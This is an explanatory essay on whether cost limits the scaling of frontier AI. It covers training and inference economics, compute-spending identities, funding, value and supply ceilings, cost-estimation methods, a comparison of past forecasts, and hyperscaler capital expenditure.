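# Does cost limit how far frontier AI can scale?

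## What does it mean to say that cost limits AI?

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given date. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them. Each generation has cost several times more than the last, largely because developers have improved their models by using more computation. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the computation that goes into a frontier language model has grown about 5x a year since 2020, and that the cost grows 3.5x a year. At that rate, the cost becomes about 150 times larger in four years, so some people worry that developers will run out of money before they run out of chips or ideas. Hock Tan, who runs the chip designer Broadcom, said in October 2026 that capital may be the biggest constraint on the AI build-out (Chen, *Intel and Broadcom chiefs*, 2026).

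The claim that cost limits AI can mean two things. The first is that the next model, or the one after that, will cost more to train than anyone can pay. Training is the computation that produces a model before anyone uses it. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) gave an early and mild version of this claim in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, warning that on current trends only the best-funded organisations could finance frontier models. If those trends continued long enough, even those organisations would be unable to pay.

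The other claim is about inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. In this case, someone pays to train the model and it works, but each answer costs so much to produce that few customers or tasks justify the expense.

Cost could limit either the training or the running of AI models, with different results. If training becomes unaffordable, capability stalls while existing models get cheaper and spread. If running the models becomes unaffordable, capability keeps rising, but few can pay to use it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the path from human-level AI to AI well beyond it, holds that the point where further investment or running large systems stops being viable depends on the economic returns the AI itself produces.

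Both claims are about the cost of building the most capable AI at any given time. They can hold even though the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls quickly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, concludes that "a determined state can always build last year's model".

### What the money buys

Training a frontier model can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Inference then uses chips again every time someone asks a question. The common unit for both is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) uses the standard rule of thumb that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token of training text. A parameter is an adjustable number inside the model, and a token is roughly three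 quarters of an English word. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token the model handles. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A 1,000-token answer needs 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so training takes as much computation as 30 billion such answers.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert fleets of them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) compares each chip's rated 8-bit operations with the H100's 1,979 trillion a second. Amazon's Trainium2, rated at 1,299 trillion, counts as about 0.66 of an H100. By this measure, OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The measure uses manufacturers' specifications without adjustment and is a poor guide to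 how well a chip serves users. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a finding that capacity to run agents (models that work through long tasks with tools) grew 4.6x in a year in which raw computing capacity grew 2.6x.

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in one recent quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). A company can train models without buying these assets itself, and OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent them. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour in 2024, which comes to about $17,000 for one such chip over a full year.

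Amortised cost is the part of an asset's price that accountants charge to the project that used it. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware behind GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, cost $800 million to buy, while the final training run cost $40 million in amortised hardware and energy. They assume a chip loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips arrive, and they charge the run only for the value lost while it used the chips. If a new $1 billion cluster spent its first three months on one run, that run would be charged roughly $80 million, and the cluster could then be used for other work.

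Both GPT-4 figures are correct, but they are useful for different questions. The $40 million figure helps in judging whether the model made business sense, while the $800 million figure shows how much money a developer needed up front, and therefore who could compete. An argument that takes its growth rate from one figure and its dollar level from the other will be off by a factor of ten or more.

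### How fast spending has to grow

Nearly everything quantitative about the cost limit rests on one identity:

growth in compute bought = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Compute is the amount of computation, and price-performance is the computing power that a dollar of hardware buys. Suppose developers want compute to grow 4x a year and price-performance improves 1.3x a year. Spending must then grow by 4 ÷ 1.3, or about 3.1x a year. After three years, the annual bill is about 29 times what it was.

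The result is fairly sensitive to how quickly hardware improves. Epoch AI now estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49x a year since 2023, well above the 1.3x that many earlier calculations assumed. At the higher rate, spending must grow 2.7x a year to sustain 4x growth in compute, which multiplies spending by 19 over three years instead of 29. That is still far faster than any economy grows. As a rough check on the identity, dividing the 5x growth in training compute on Epoch's dashboard by 1.49 gives about 3.4x, close to the 3.5x growth in training cost that the dashboard reports separately. The periods do not quite match, so the agreement is partly luck.

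The identity describes compute bought in a given year, but the total stock of working chips grows differently. If spending stayed flat while chips improved 1.3x a year, a buyer who started from nothing would own 2.3 times as much compute after the second year as after the first, and 1.7 times as much after the third as after the second (ignoring chips that wear out). A freeze in spending would therefore slow the growth of compute gradually rather than stop it abruptly.

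The identity also leaves out algorithmic efficiency, which is how little compute a given level of capability requires. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that better training methods raise this efficiency about 3x a year. Capability can therefore rise faster than compute, so a limit on spending limits capability only indirectly.

We can also measure the same growth in chips instead of dollars. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario about the next few years of AI, projects that the world's AI compute will grow about 2.2x a year, with chips becoming 1.35x more efficient and factories producing 1.65x more of them. If a spending plan requires 4x growth when supply grows only 2.2x, the plan will fail regardless of its budget, unless the buyer takes chips from someone else.

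### Three ceilings

That last case shows why "we can't afford it" is too vague. At least three different ceilings hide in the phrase.

The funding ceiling is the most money a payer can raise. It is far higher than the cash a company has, because lenders will lend against future income. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced a $50 billion infrastructure programme in November 2025, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since provided for it. But lenders have limits. *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI cut the target of a funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and that a large European bank is close to the most it can lend to the technology sector.

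The value ceiling is what the result is worth to whoever pays. A company can have the money and still be right not to spend it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, says that companies may cut their investments sharply if they fail to bring in revenue, and that the 5x annual growth in training compute would then slow. A government's ceiling may differ, since a state can want a model for reasons other than sales.

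Hao and Merrill try to calculate the value ceiling for a commercial firm. In their model, each customer has a minimum quality below which the product is useless, so a better AI model brings in more customers and commands a higher price. The optimal training budget then depends on how quickly these gains taper off. If each doubling of quality adds the same fixed amount to what buyers will pay, current training budgets are larger than a profit-seeking firm would choose. Today's spending is optimal only if willingness to pay rises almost in proportion to quality, hardware keeps improving, and data do not run short. The model gives the firm a monopoly, a serious simplification for an industry where rivals match each other within months, but it shows how optimistic about demand a firm must be to justify present budgets.

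The supply ceiling is the most that money can buy when chips and power are scarce. Wallstreet-online's *Kapital bremst KI-Aktien ohne Cashflow* (2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, admitted in November 2025 that the company had AI chips in storage that it could not install for lack of a power connection. More money would not have got those chips running that month. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a large order of chips takes about half a year, a data centre one to two years, and a new leading-edge chip factory four to five years.

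Imagining that a developer receives another $10 billion helps to tell the limits apart. If the developer soon has more working chips, funding was the limit. If it would rather return the money to shareholders, the limit was value. If it spends the money outbidding a rival for the same chips, the limit was supply.

In practice the ceilings affect one another. A shortage of chips raises their price, so it looks like a cost problem in the accounts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) mentions a rise of about 30% in the hourly price of AI chips in the first months of 2026, which would cancel a year of 1.3x improvement in price-performance for anyone renting at the market rate. Doubt about value reduces how much lenders will advance. The essay on lead times adds that investors who are unsure of the returns prefer to expand in steps and see results before committing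 more, and that each tenfold increase in scale lengthens the wait for those results by about a year.

### Paying once and paying per answer

Training is a fixed cost. The developer pays it once, whether ten people use the model or a billion. Inference is a cost per use. With n parameters, d tokens of training text, t tokens sold, and hardware that delivers E FLOP per dollar, Hao and Merrill write the total as

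cost = (6nd + 2nt) / E

The two terms are equal when t = 3d. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has used as much computation in service as in training once it has handled 30 trillion. (The formula counts arithmetic only. Real serving costs also depend on memory and on how busy the chips are.)

The fixed cost per token falls as usage grows. A $1 billion training run adds $10 to the price of each million tokens if it is spread over 100 trillion tokens, and $1 if it is spread over 1,000 trillion. Higher usage does much less to reduce the cost of serving each token. If serving a million tokens takes $5 of chip time, a developer can't profitably serve a customer who would use them on a task worth $3, however large the market grows. That changes only if chips get cheaper or the developer finds a way to do the task with less computation.

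The firm's best choices in the model make the division plain. Write v for the most that any buyer would pay for a token at the model's level of quality, and δ for how fast the price must drop to sell one more. The number of tokens that maximises profit is

t* = (v − 2n/E) / 2δ

Training cost does not appear in it. Once the model exists, that money is spent, and only the cost of serving decides how widely the firm sells. If 2n/E is greater than v, the firm sells nothing at all, which is the inference claim in its purest form. Training cost comes in one step earlier, in the decision whether to build:

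profit = (v − 2n/E)² / 4δ − 6nd/E

A model is worth training only if the revenue from its market, minus the cost of serving it, exceeds the cost of training it. A high training cost therefore limits which models get built, though a growing market relaxes that limit. A high inference cost limits which tasks a model is used for once it exists. It also makes training harder to justify, because a model that few can afford to run brings in little revenue to cover its training cost.

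Developers can shift some cost between training a model and running it. Adding parameters raises both costs, but adding training text raises only the training cost. A smaller model trained on more text can therefore be cheaper to run than a larger one of similar quality. Having a model write out long reasoning before it answers shifts cost from training to running, and so to the user.

The ceilings apply to inference as well as to training. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Such a shortfall is a supply ceiling on use, because there are too few chips to serve customers who are willing to pay.

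### Where opinion divides

Some analysts expect money to become the limit within a few years. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* argues that once the leading developers are using the world's spare compute, 4x annual growth would require capital expenditure to more than double every year, which is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Others expect revenue to pay for the growth, as *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* does for the near term, or look to states, which could fund a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. A third group expects physical supply to become the limit first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, expects training runs to grow roughly another 10,000x before they reach limits on power, and then perhaps on chips or data.

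These three positions are closer than they sound. Researchers at Epoch AI have written in support of all three, often about different years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) converts OpenAI's reported forecasts of its own spending into computation and finds that growth in computation slows from about 2028.

Much of the disagreement about money is over whether revenue can keep growing about 3x a year, the rate at which the identity requires spending to grow. So far it has. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 to reach $30 billion at the start of 2026, and rose to $105 billion by August. The sum is rough because the two companies book sales through cloud partners differently. Revenue on that scale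 does not yet pay for the build-out, since five technology companies spent more than twice as much on property and equipment in one quarter.

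## What does a frontier model cost, and how did earlier forecasts fare?

The companies that train closed frontier models do not publish what each one cost, so nearly every public figure is an outsider's estimate, though executives occasionally give hints. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the cost of GPT-4 at "more than" $100 million. Cottier and colleagues estimate $40 million, but their figure covers only the final training run, while Altman was probably also counting the work that led up to it.

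### Estimating a training run from the outside

A cost estimate starts with chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. Some developers disclose this figure. For other models, the estimator divides the training compute by the chips' actual speed, which is well below their rated speed. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), an early attempt to measure training runs, usually assumed a third of the rated speed.

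To estimate hardware costs, Cottier and colleagues multiply the price of each chip by about 1.64 to cover the rest of its server, then by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. Their estimate is less reliable for Google's own chips, called TPUs, because Google doesn't sell them. For those, they average a guess at the manufacturing cost with the price of a comparable Nvidia chip, which gives about $5,000 per TPU.

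Finally comes the amortisation, in which the 28% annual loss of value enters as 0.14 of a factor of ten per year:

value at start = purchase cost × 10^(−0.14 × years since the chip became available)

cost of run = value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.322

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.322 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10. Electricity comes on top.

BLOOM is a good model to try this on because its developers published the chip-hours and some information about the budget. It is an open language model with 176 billion parameters, released in 2022 by a research collaboration called BigScience.

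1. The developers used 1,161,261 chip-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, each doing about 150 trillion operations a second (48% of the rated speed). That makes roughly 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. An estimator who knew only this total and the speed could divide back to the chip-hours.
2. An A100 sold for about $15,000 in 2020. Multiplying by 1.66, the server factor for this particular chip, and by 1.23 for the network gives about $30,600.
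3. If training began a year and a half after the chip became available, each chip had kept about 62% of that value, or $18,900.
4. The run used 132.6 chip-years. Multiplying 132.6 by 0.322 and by $18,900 gives $0.81 million.
5. Suppose each chip's share of its server can draw 0.8 kilowatts and averages 75% of that, cooling adds a quarter, and electricity costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. The electricity bill is then about $0.07 million.

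The total is about $0.88 million, and Cottier and colleagues arrive at $0.8 to $0.9 million. The whole project had a grant of about €3 million, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests the run actually cost about $1.2 million. The method's estimate was roughly a quarter below that.

The amortised method did worse on OPT-175B than on BLOOM. Meta's developers logged a cost of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million, while the amortised estimate was $0.7 million. Pricing the same chip-hours at cloud rental rates came closer for OPT ($1.5 million) but overshot for BLOOM ($1.99 million). On average, the rental method gives figures about twice as high as the amortised method. Both models suggest that the amortised figures are too low, though two models are a small sample.

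For models trained on chips with a known price, the 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 4 times the cost estimate, or from $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4's final training run. Most of the uncertainty comes from the price of the chips and the number of chip-hours. The depreciation rate matters less. Raising it from 0.14 to 0.18 adds only 10% to the average cost, because faster depreciation means the run uses up more of each chip's value but also means the chip is worth less when training begins.

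Estimates of cost growth are more reliable than estimates of cost itself, because an error that affects every year equally cancels out. Across 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release, the amortised cost of the final training run grew 2.4x a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. Using rental prices instead gives 2.5x a year. Leaving out the models trained on TPUs raises the rate to about 3x.

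The team used this to forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and 3.8 years of growth at 2.4x per year would raise its $40 million cost to $1.1 billion.

The forecast understates how much the choice of starting year matters. If the trend is measured from 2020 instead of 2016, the cost of the final training run has grown 3.5x a year. At that rate, starting from GPT-4's $40 million, the cost would have reached $1 billion by the autumn of 2025 and would reach $4.7 billion by the start of 2027.

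### Everything else on the bill

Developers use a lot of compute outside the final training run. They train smaller versions to test a design, restart runs that fail, and fine-tune and evaluate the finished model. Smaller versions account for at least 14% of the compute used for GPT-3 and about 63% for BLOOM. OPT's developers put their total compute at roughly twice that of the main run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that total compute is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2.

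The team roughly estimated that staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing the four models they examined closely. They counted the contributors named on each model's paper, assumed that a typical one spent 20% of a full-time job on the project, and priced a full-time year at about $330,000, including shares in the company.

This explains why the two figures for GPT-4 differ. Its final run cost $40 million, but the amortised hardware for its whole development cost $90 million. Across the four models, hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total cost, so GPT-4 would have cost between $140 million and $190 million in total, which is consistent with Altman's figure of "more than" $100 million.

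Inference is a separate expense, but it runs on the same kinds of chips and appears in the same company accounts. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
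| Compute for inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | (counted with staff) | 27% | 15% |

The Chinese figures come from the two companies' share listing documents. The Anthropic column is less certain because it comes from press reports of the company's projections from near the end of the year.

Anthropic has since filed for a share listing of its own, and the filing gives firmer numbers for 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the company's compute bill for the first half of the year at $8.95 billion. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, and serving free users cost at most $0.64 billion. At least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and the company's internal use of its models.

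A year earlier, serving customers took up to 44% of a much smaller bill. That share is now at most 27%, even though revenue has grown fourteenfold. Anthropic told investors that it had too few chips to meet customer demand, which may partly explain the low share.

Even these accounts don't show what a single model cost. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how much goes to training, research and serving. An experiment in March may contribute to three models or none. As companies release models more often, the reported cost of a model increasingly depends partly on how the company allocates shared expenses, and outsiders can check only its total spending.

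That total is growing very fast. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a November 2026 estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half of the year. At that rate, it would spend close to $40 billion over a full year, compared with $433 million in 2023. The estimated growth rate of 4x a year fits the 2025 figures. Quadrupling $433 million twice gives $6.9 billion, and the two compute lines in Anthropic's column above add up to $6.8 billion. The filing shows the same growth rate, with second-quarter compute and infrastructure costs four times those of a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*.

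OpenAI's compute spending started from a higher level and has grown more slowly, at about 3x a year. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025. Epoch AI notes that press reports put OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill at $16 billion, which is consistent with his testimony. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* describes the $50 billion as a commitment.

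A $1 billion training run is small next to these budgets, at 2% of OpenAI's compute spending for 2026. A developer could therefore do a much larger run for a while without raising new money, by moving chips away from experiments or customers. But it would then have fewer experiments to guide what it trains and less revenue from customers.

### The price of a gigawatt

Developers now tend to describe their computing capacity in gigawatts of electrical power. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to operate. Servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning one. On a smaller scale, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts, by the estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?*

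OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. At $38 billion per gigawatt, building the additional 1.3 gigawatts required an investment of about $49 billion. OpenAI rents most of its capacity, so its own bill that year was about a third of that sum, and the owners of the data centres have to recover the rest from later rent.

The same figures give a rough price for a very large training run. Spread over five years, the $38 billion comes to $7.6 billion a year, and operating costs raise that to $8.5 billion. A run that used the entire gigawatt for three months would therefore cost about $2.1 billion. No developer is known to have trained a model in quite this way, but runs are approaching that scale. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues extended the trend in power use from Google's Gemini Ultra, which needed about 35 megawatts, and projected that a single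 run would draw a gigawatt during 2028.

A developer that rents during a shortage may pay far more than this. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of its successor, Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has the capacity of about 300,000 H100s, so if the money bought Colossus 1 alone, the price would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour. The true rate is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI still suspects a large premium. Estimates based on hardware costs leave out any such premium.

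### What do the 2026 models cost?

Most answers extrapolate from past growth in training compute. Epoch AI reports that the training compute of the five largest models at each point has grown 5x a year, or by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. The data are weakest for the newest models, where they would be most useful. Epoch AI says it has only limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, and there are no reliable public estimates of training compute for the closed models of 2026.

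Not every new model follows the trend. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year. A new flagship doesn't always cost several times more than the last, and it can cost less.

Published figures for 2026 disagree. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that a frontier training programme costs hundreds of millions of dollars this year, rising to between $1 billion and $3 billion per model in late 2027. That estimate is based partly on a consultancy's work. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, puts a frontier run in 2026 at roughly $1.5 billion. Both 2026 figures are below the $2.1 billion for a full gigawatt over three months. The evidence doesn't settle whether a 2026 run cost $500 million or $2 billion.

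Matsuoka, a supercomputing researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, goes on to project that a frontier run will cost $18 billion by 2030, or $38 billion if memory chips stay scarce. He assumes that training compute grows 2.5x a year. In the cheaper case the cost of each FLOP falls 25% a year, and in the dearer case only 10%, because memory has become the largest part of the cost of an AI chip and its price does not fall the way that of computing power has. Over four years the sums are:

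$1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.75)⁴ = $18.5 billion

$1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.90)⁴ = $38.4 billion

A small change in a number produces a much larger change in its fourth power. The table uses Matsuoka's starting point with the rates that Epoch AI reports.

| Growth in training compute | Change in hardware | Growth in cost per year | Cost of a run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x a year (Matsuoka, base case) | cost per FLOP falls 25% a year | 1.88x | $18 billion |
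| 2.5x a year (Matsuoka, shortage) | cost per FLOP falls 10% a year | 2.25x | $38 billion |
| 2.5x a year | 1.49x more performance per dollar each year | 1.68x | $12 billion |
| 5x a year | 1.49x more performance per dollar each year | 3.36x | $190 billion |

If the 2026 run cost $500 million instead of $1.5 billion, every figure in the last column drops to a third.

Matsuoka projects much slower growth in compute than the historical trend. His 2.5x happens to equal the rate at which the total computing power of newly sold AI chips has been growing, so under his projection training runs expand only as fast as the supply of new chips. The faster trend of 5x a year could not continue until 2030 without runs that last much longer or data centres on a scale that no developer has planned. At today's cost per gigawatt, an $18 billion run would use eight to nine gigawatts of data centre capacity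 for three months, which is a lot but less than the "low double-digit" number of gigawatts that OpenAI internally forecasts for 2027. A $190 billion run would use about 90 gigawatts, so that figure is better read as a sign that the trend must slow.

Reaching last year's frontier, meanwhile, gets cheaper. Matsuoka expects that cost to fall towards $5 million.

### Earlier forecasts of a ceiling

People have predicted since at least 2018 that cost would limit the growth of training compute. That year, OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year since 2012, and it expected that "cost will eventually limit" the practice of adding more chips. But it concluded that the trend might well continue for several more years. The largest runs used hardware that cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent $1 trillion a year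 on computer hardware. Companies also ran far more chips for inference than for training and could redirect some of them to training.

Two months later, in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) tried to estimate when the growth in compute would end. He started from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, which he estimated cost about $10 million including experiments. If compute grew tenfold a year and hardware became ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years, the cost of the largest training run would grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

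The ceiling depends on who is paying. Amazon and Google each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development, so Carey took $20 billion as the most a company could spend on one experiment. For the US government he took $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, roughly what the Manhattan Project cost at its peak. Companies would hit their limit after 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government after 5 to 6. A thousandfold gain from specialised chips would add 3 or 4 years, so he put the outer limit at about ten years.

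Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the best-known forecasts from inside the industry. Meyer reports that in August 2023 Amodei suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model".

| Forecast | What it said | What happened | Premise that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Tenfold annual growth in compute could last several more years | Growth nearly stopped until 2021; the average since 2020 is about 5x a year | Developers would go on paying for ever larger runs without a break |
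| Carey, 2018 | Tenfold growth ends within 3.5 to 10 years, at $20 billion or $200 billion per run | It ended almost at once, when runs cost around $10 million | Spending would climb until it reached the payer's limit |
| Amodei, 2023 | A $1 billion model in 2024, perhaps a $10 billion model by 2025 | Anthropic's compute for all research and training in 2025 cost $4.1 billion | Spending on a single run would grow tenfold in a year |
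| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | A $1 billion run by the start of 2027 | Estimates for 2026 run from hundreds of millions of dollars to $1.5 billion | None so far |

A forum post titled *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* compared the largest runs of 2018 to 2021 with OpenAI's trend. Compute had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but it doubled less than once in the next three years. By 2021, staying on the trend would have required a run about 100 times larger than GPT-3. Since GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 to $12 million, that run would have cost $0.5 to $1.2 billion.

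Lack of funds can't explain the slowdown, because Google could have paid for a larger training run. The largest runs cost about as much in 2020 as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, and both costs were less than a thousandth of Carey's limit for a company. More likely, nobody yet had reason to think that a billion-dollar model would earn back its cost, which is the kind of value ceiling described in the previous section. Engineering may have contributed too, since OpenAI had pointed out that only a limited number of chips could usefully work on one model.

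Carey's forecasts were better than they look in the table. He presented his dates as upper bounds and wrote that the trend might end earlier if AI research turned out to be less useful than people hoped. His range for hardware progress has also held, since Epoch AI's figure of 1.49x a year means a tenfold improvement in a little under six years. He was also right about his central claim that growth at that pace couldn't continue. If it had continued to 2026, it would have led to a training run costing more than $5 trillion. Brockman told a congressional committee in 2018 that he expected the trend to last another five years, a prediction Carey called "bold".

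He treated the research budgets of 2017 as a fixed limit on what a company could spend, and that assumption has proved wrong. OpenAI, which had no product to sell in 2017, plans to spend two and a half times his $20 billion limit on compute in 2026. The five largest builders of data centres together now spend more than ten times that limit on property and equipment in a single quarter. Even so, as far as anyone outside the companies knows, no single training run has yet cost $20 billion.

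Whether Amodei's remarks were accurate depends on which cost he meant. At 4x annual growth from $433 million, Anthropic's entire compute bill for 2024 was about $1.7 billion, so a run with an amortised cost of $1 billion would have taken more than half of it. Anthropic could not have afforded a $10 billion run in 2025, and such a run would have taken most of OpenAI's $16 billion compute bill.

If he meant the price of buying the hardware, he was about right. By the end of 2025, one of Amazon's data centre sites held chips for Anthropic with the computing power of about 500,000 H100s, and hardware on that scale costs well over $10 billion. Cottier's team, however, took a similar remark he made in April 2024 to mean amortised cost.

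The same ambiguity affects forecasts that are not yet due. In 2024 Epoch AI projected hardware costs of $140 billion for the most expensive model by 2030, which its director, Jaime Sevilla, called "a naive extrapolation", according to Meyer. Matsuoka's forecast of $18 to $38 billion is much lower, but it may be an amortised cost. The purchase price of training hardware is typically ten to a hundred times the amortised cost of a run, so in that case Matsuoka's figure would imply a purchase at least as large as the one Epoch AI projected.

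Lennart Heim, who studied the governance of computing power at the Centre for the Governance of AI, extended the trend and warned in 2023 that the hardware for one model could in theory cost more than annual US GDP by the mid-2030s. He did not expect anyone to spend that much. He told Meyer that a model would have to be very capable before anyone could justify putting even 1% of GDP into training it. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that developers will struggle to raise money for the next round of hardware unless investors believe the returns will justify the cost.

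## Who pays for the build-out, and can they raise enough?

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic get money from customers and investors, and spend much of it renting computing capacity. They rent from hyperscalers such as Amazon and Oracle, which own very large data centres, and from smaller specialists called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave. Both kinds of provider must pay for chips and buildings before they receive any rent, and they increasingly borrow to do it.

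The rental contracts are long. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns xAI, $1.25 billion a month through 2029, and had committed to buying more than $100 billion of services from Amazon over ten years. Landlords can show contracts like these to lenders, so the build-out depends on whether lenders will advance money against them and whether customers will eventually pay the developers enough to honour them.

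### What the hyperscalers spend

Published totals for capital expenditure differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mainly because they cover different companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta told investors they would spend more than $720 billion between them in 2026, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). *KI-Anleihen* (2026), a German summary of a report by the rating agency Fitch, includes Oracle and puts the total at $772 billion. For 2027 it lists analysts' consensus forecasts: $322 billion for Alphabet, $299 billion for Amazon, $212 billion for Meta, $205 billion for Microsoft and $91 billion for Oracle. Fitch's own forecast is lower.

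Other forecasters count more companies. Moody's adds CoreWeave, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026). S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) adds SpaceX instead. TrendForce adds four Chinese companies, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, and a Morgan Stanley estimate in *2 Konzerne zahlen über 40 Prozent* (2026) includes specialist data-centre operators. The rating agency KBRA gives a figure of $414 billion for 2025, up from $241 billion in 2024.

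| Companies covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The largest hyperscalers" | $414 billion | | | KBRA |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | | over $720 billion | | The companies |
| Those four and Oracle | | $772 billion | $1,129 billion | Fitch, citing analysts' consensus for 2027 |
| Those five and CoreWeave | | over $800 billion | over $1,000 billion | Moody's |
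| Those five and SpaceX | | | over $1,300 billion | S&P |
| Those five, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | about $465 billion (implied by the growth rate) | $957 billion | over $1,500 billion | TrendForce |
| Large cloud companies and specialist data-centre operators | | | $1,660 billion | Morgan Stanley |

The forecasts imply that spending by a fixed list of companies will grow by 46% (Fitch's five) to 60% (TrendForce's nine) in 2027, after roughly doubling in 2026. Some of the increase covers higher prices rather than more computing. Meta, for example, attributed a rise in its 2026 forecast partly to higher component prices.

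### Spending overtakes cash flow

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for the build-out from operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the five largest hyperscalers' filings since early 2023 and found that capital expenditure was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. On those trends, capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, give or take a quarter.

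The five companies spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS. Only Microsoft generated enough cash from operations to cover its spending. If anything, the forecast dates were too late. The trend lines showed spending exceeding operating cash flow in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of that year at Meta, but both companies reached that point in 2026. Spending had more than doubled in a year, rather than rising 70% as the trend implied.

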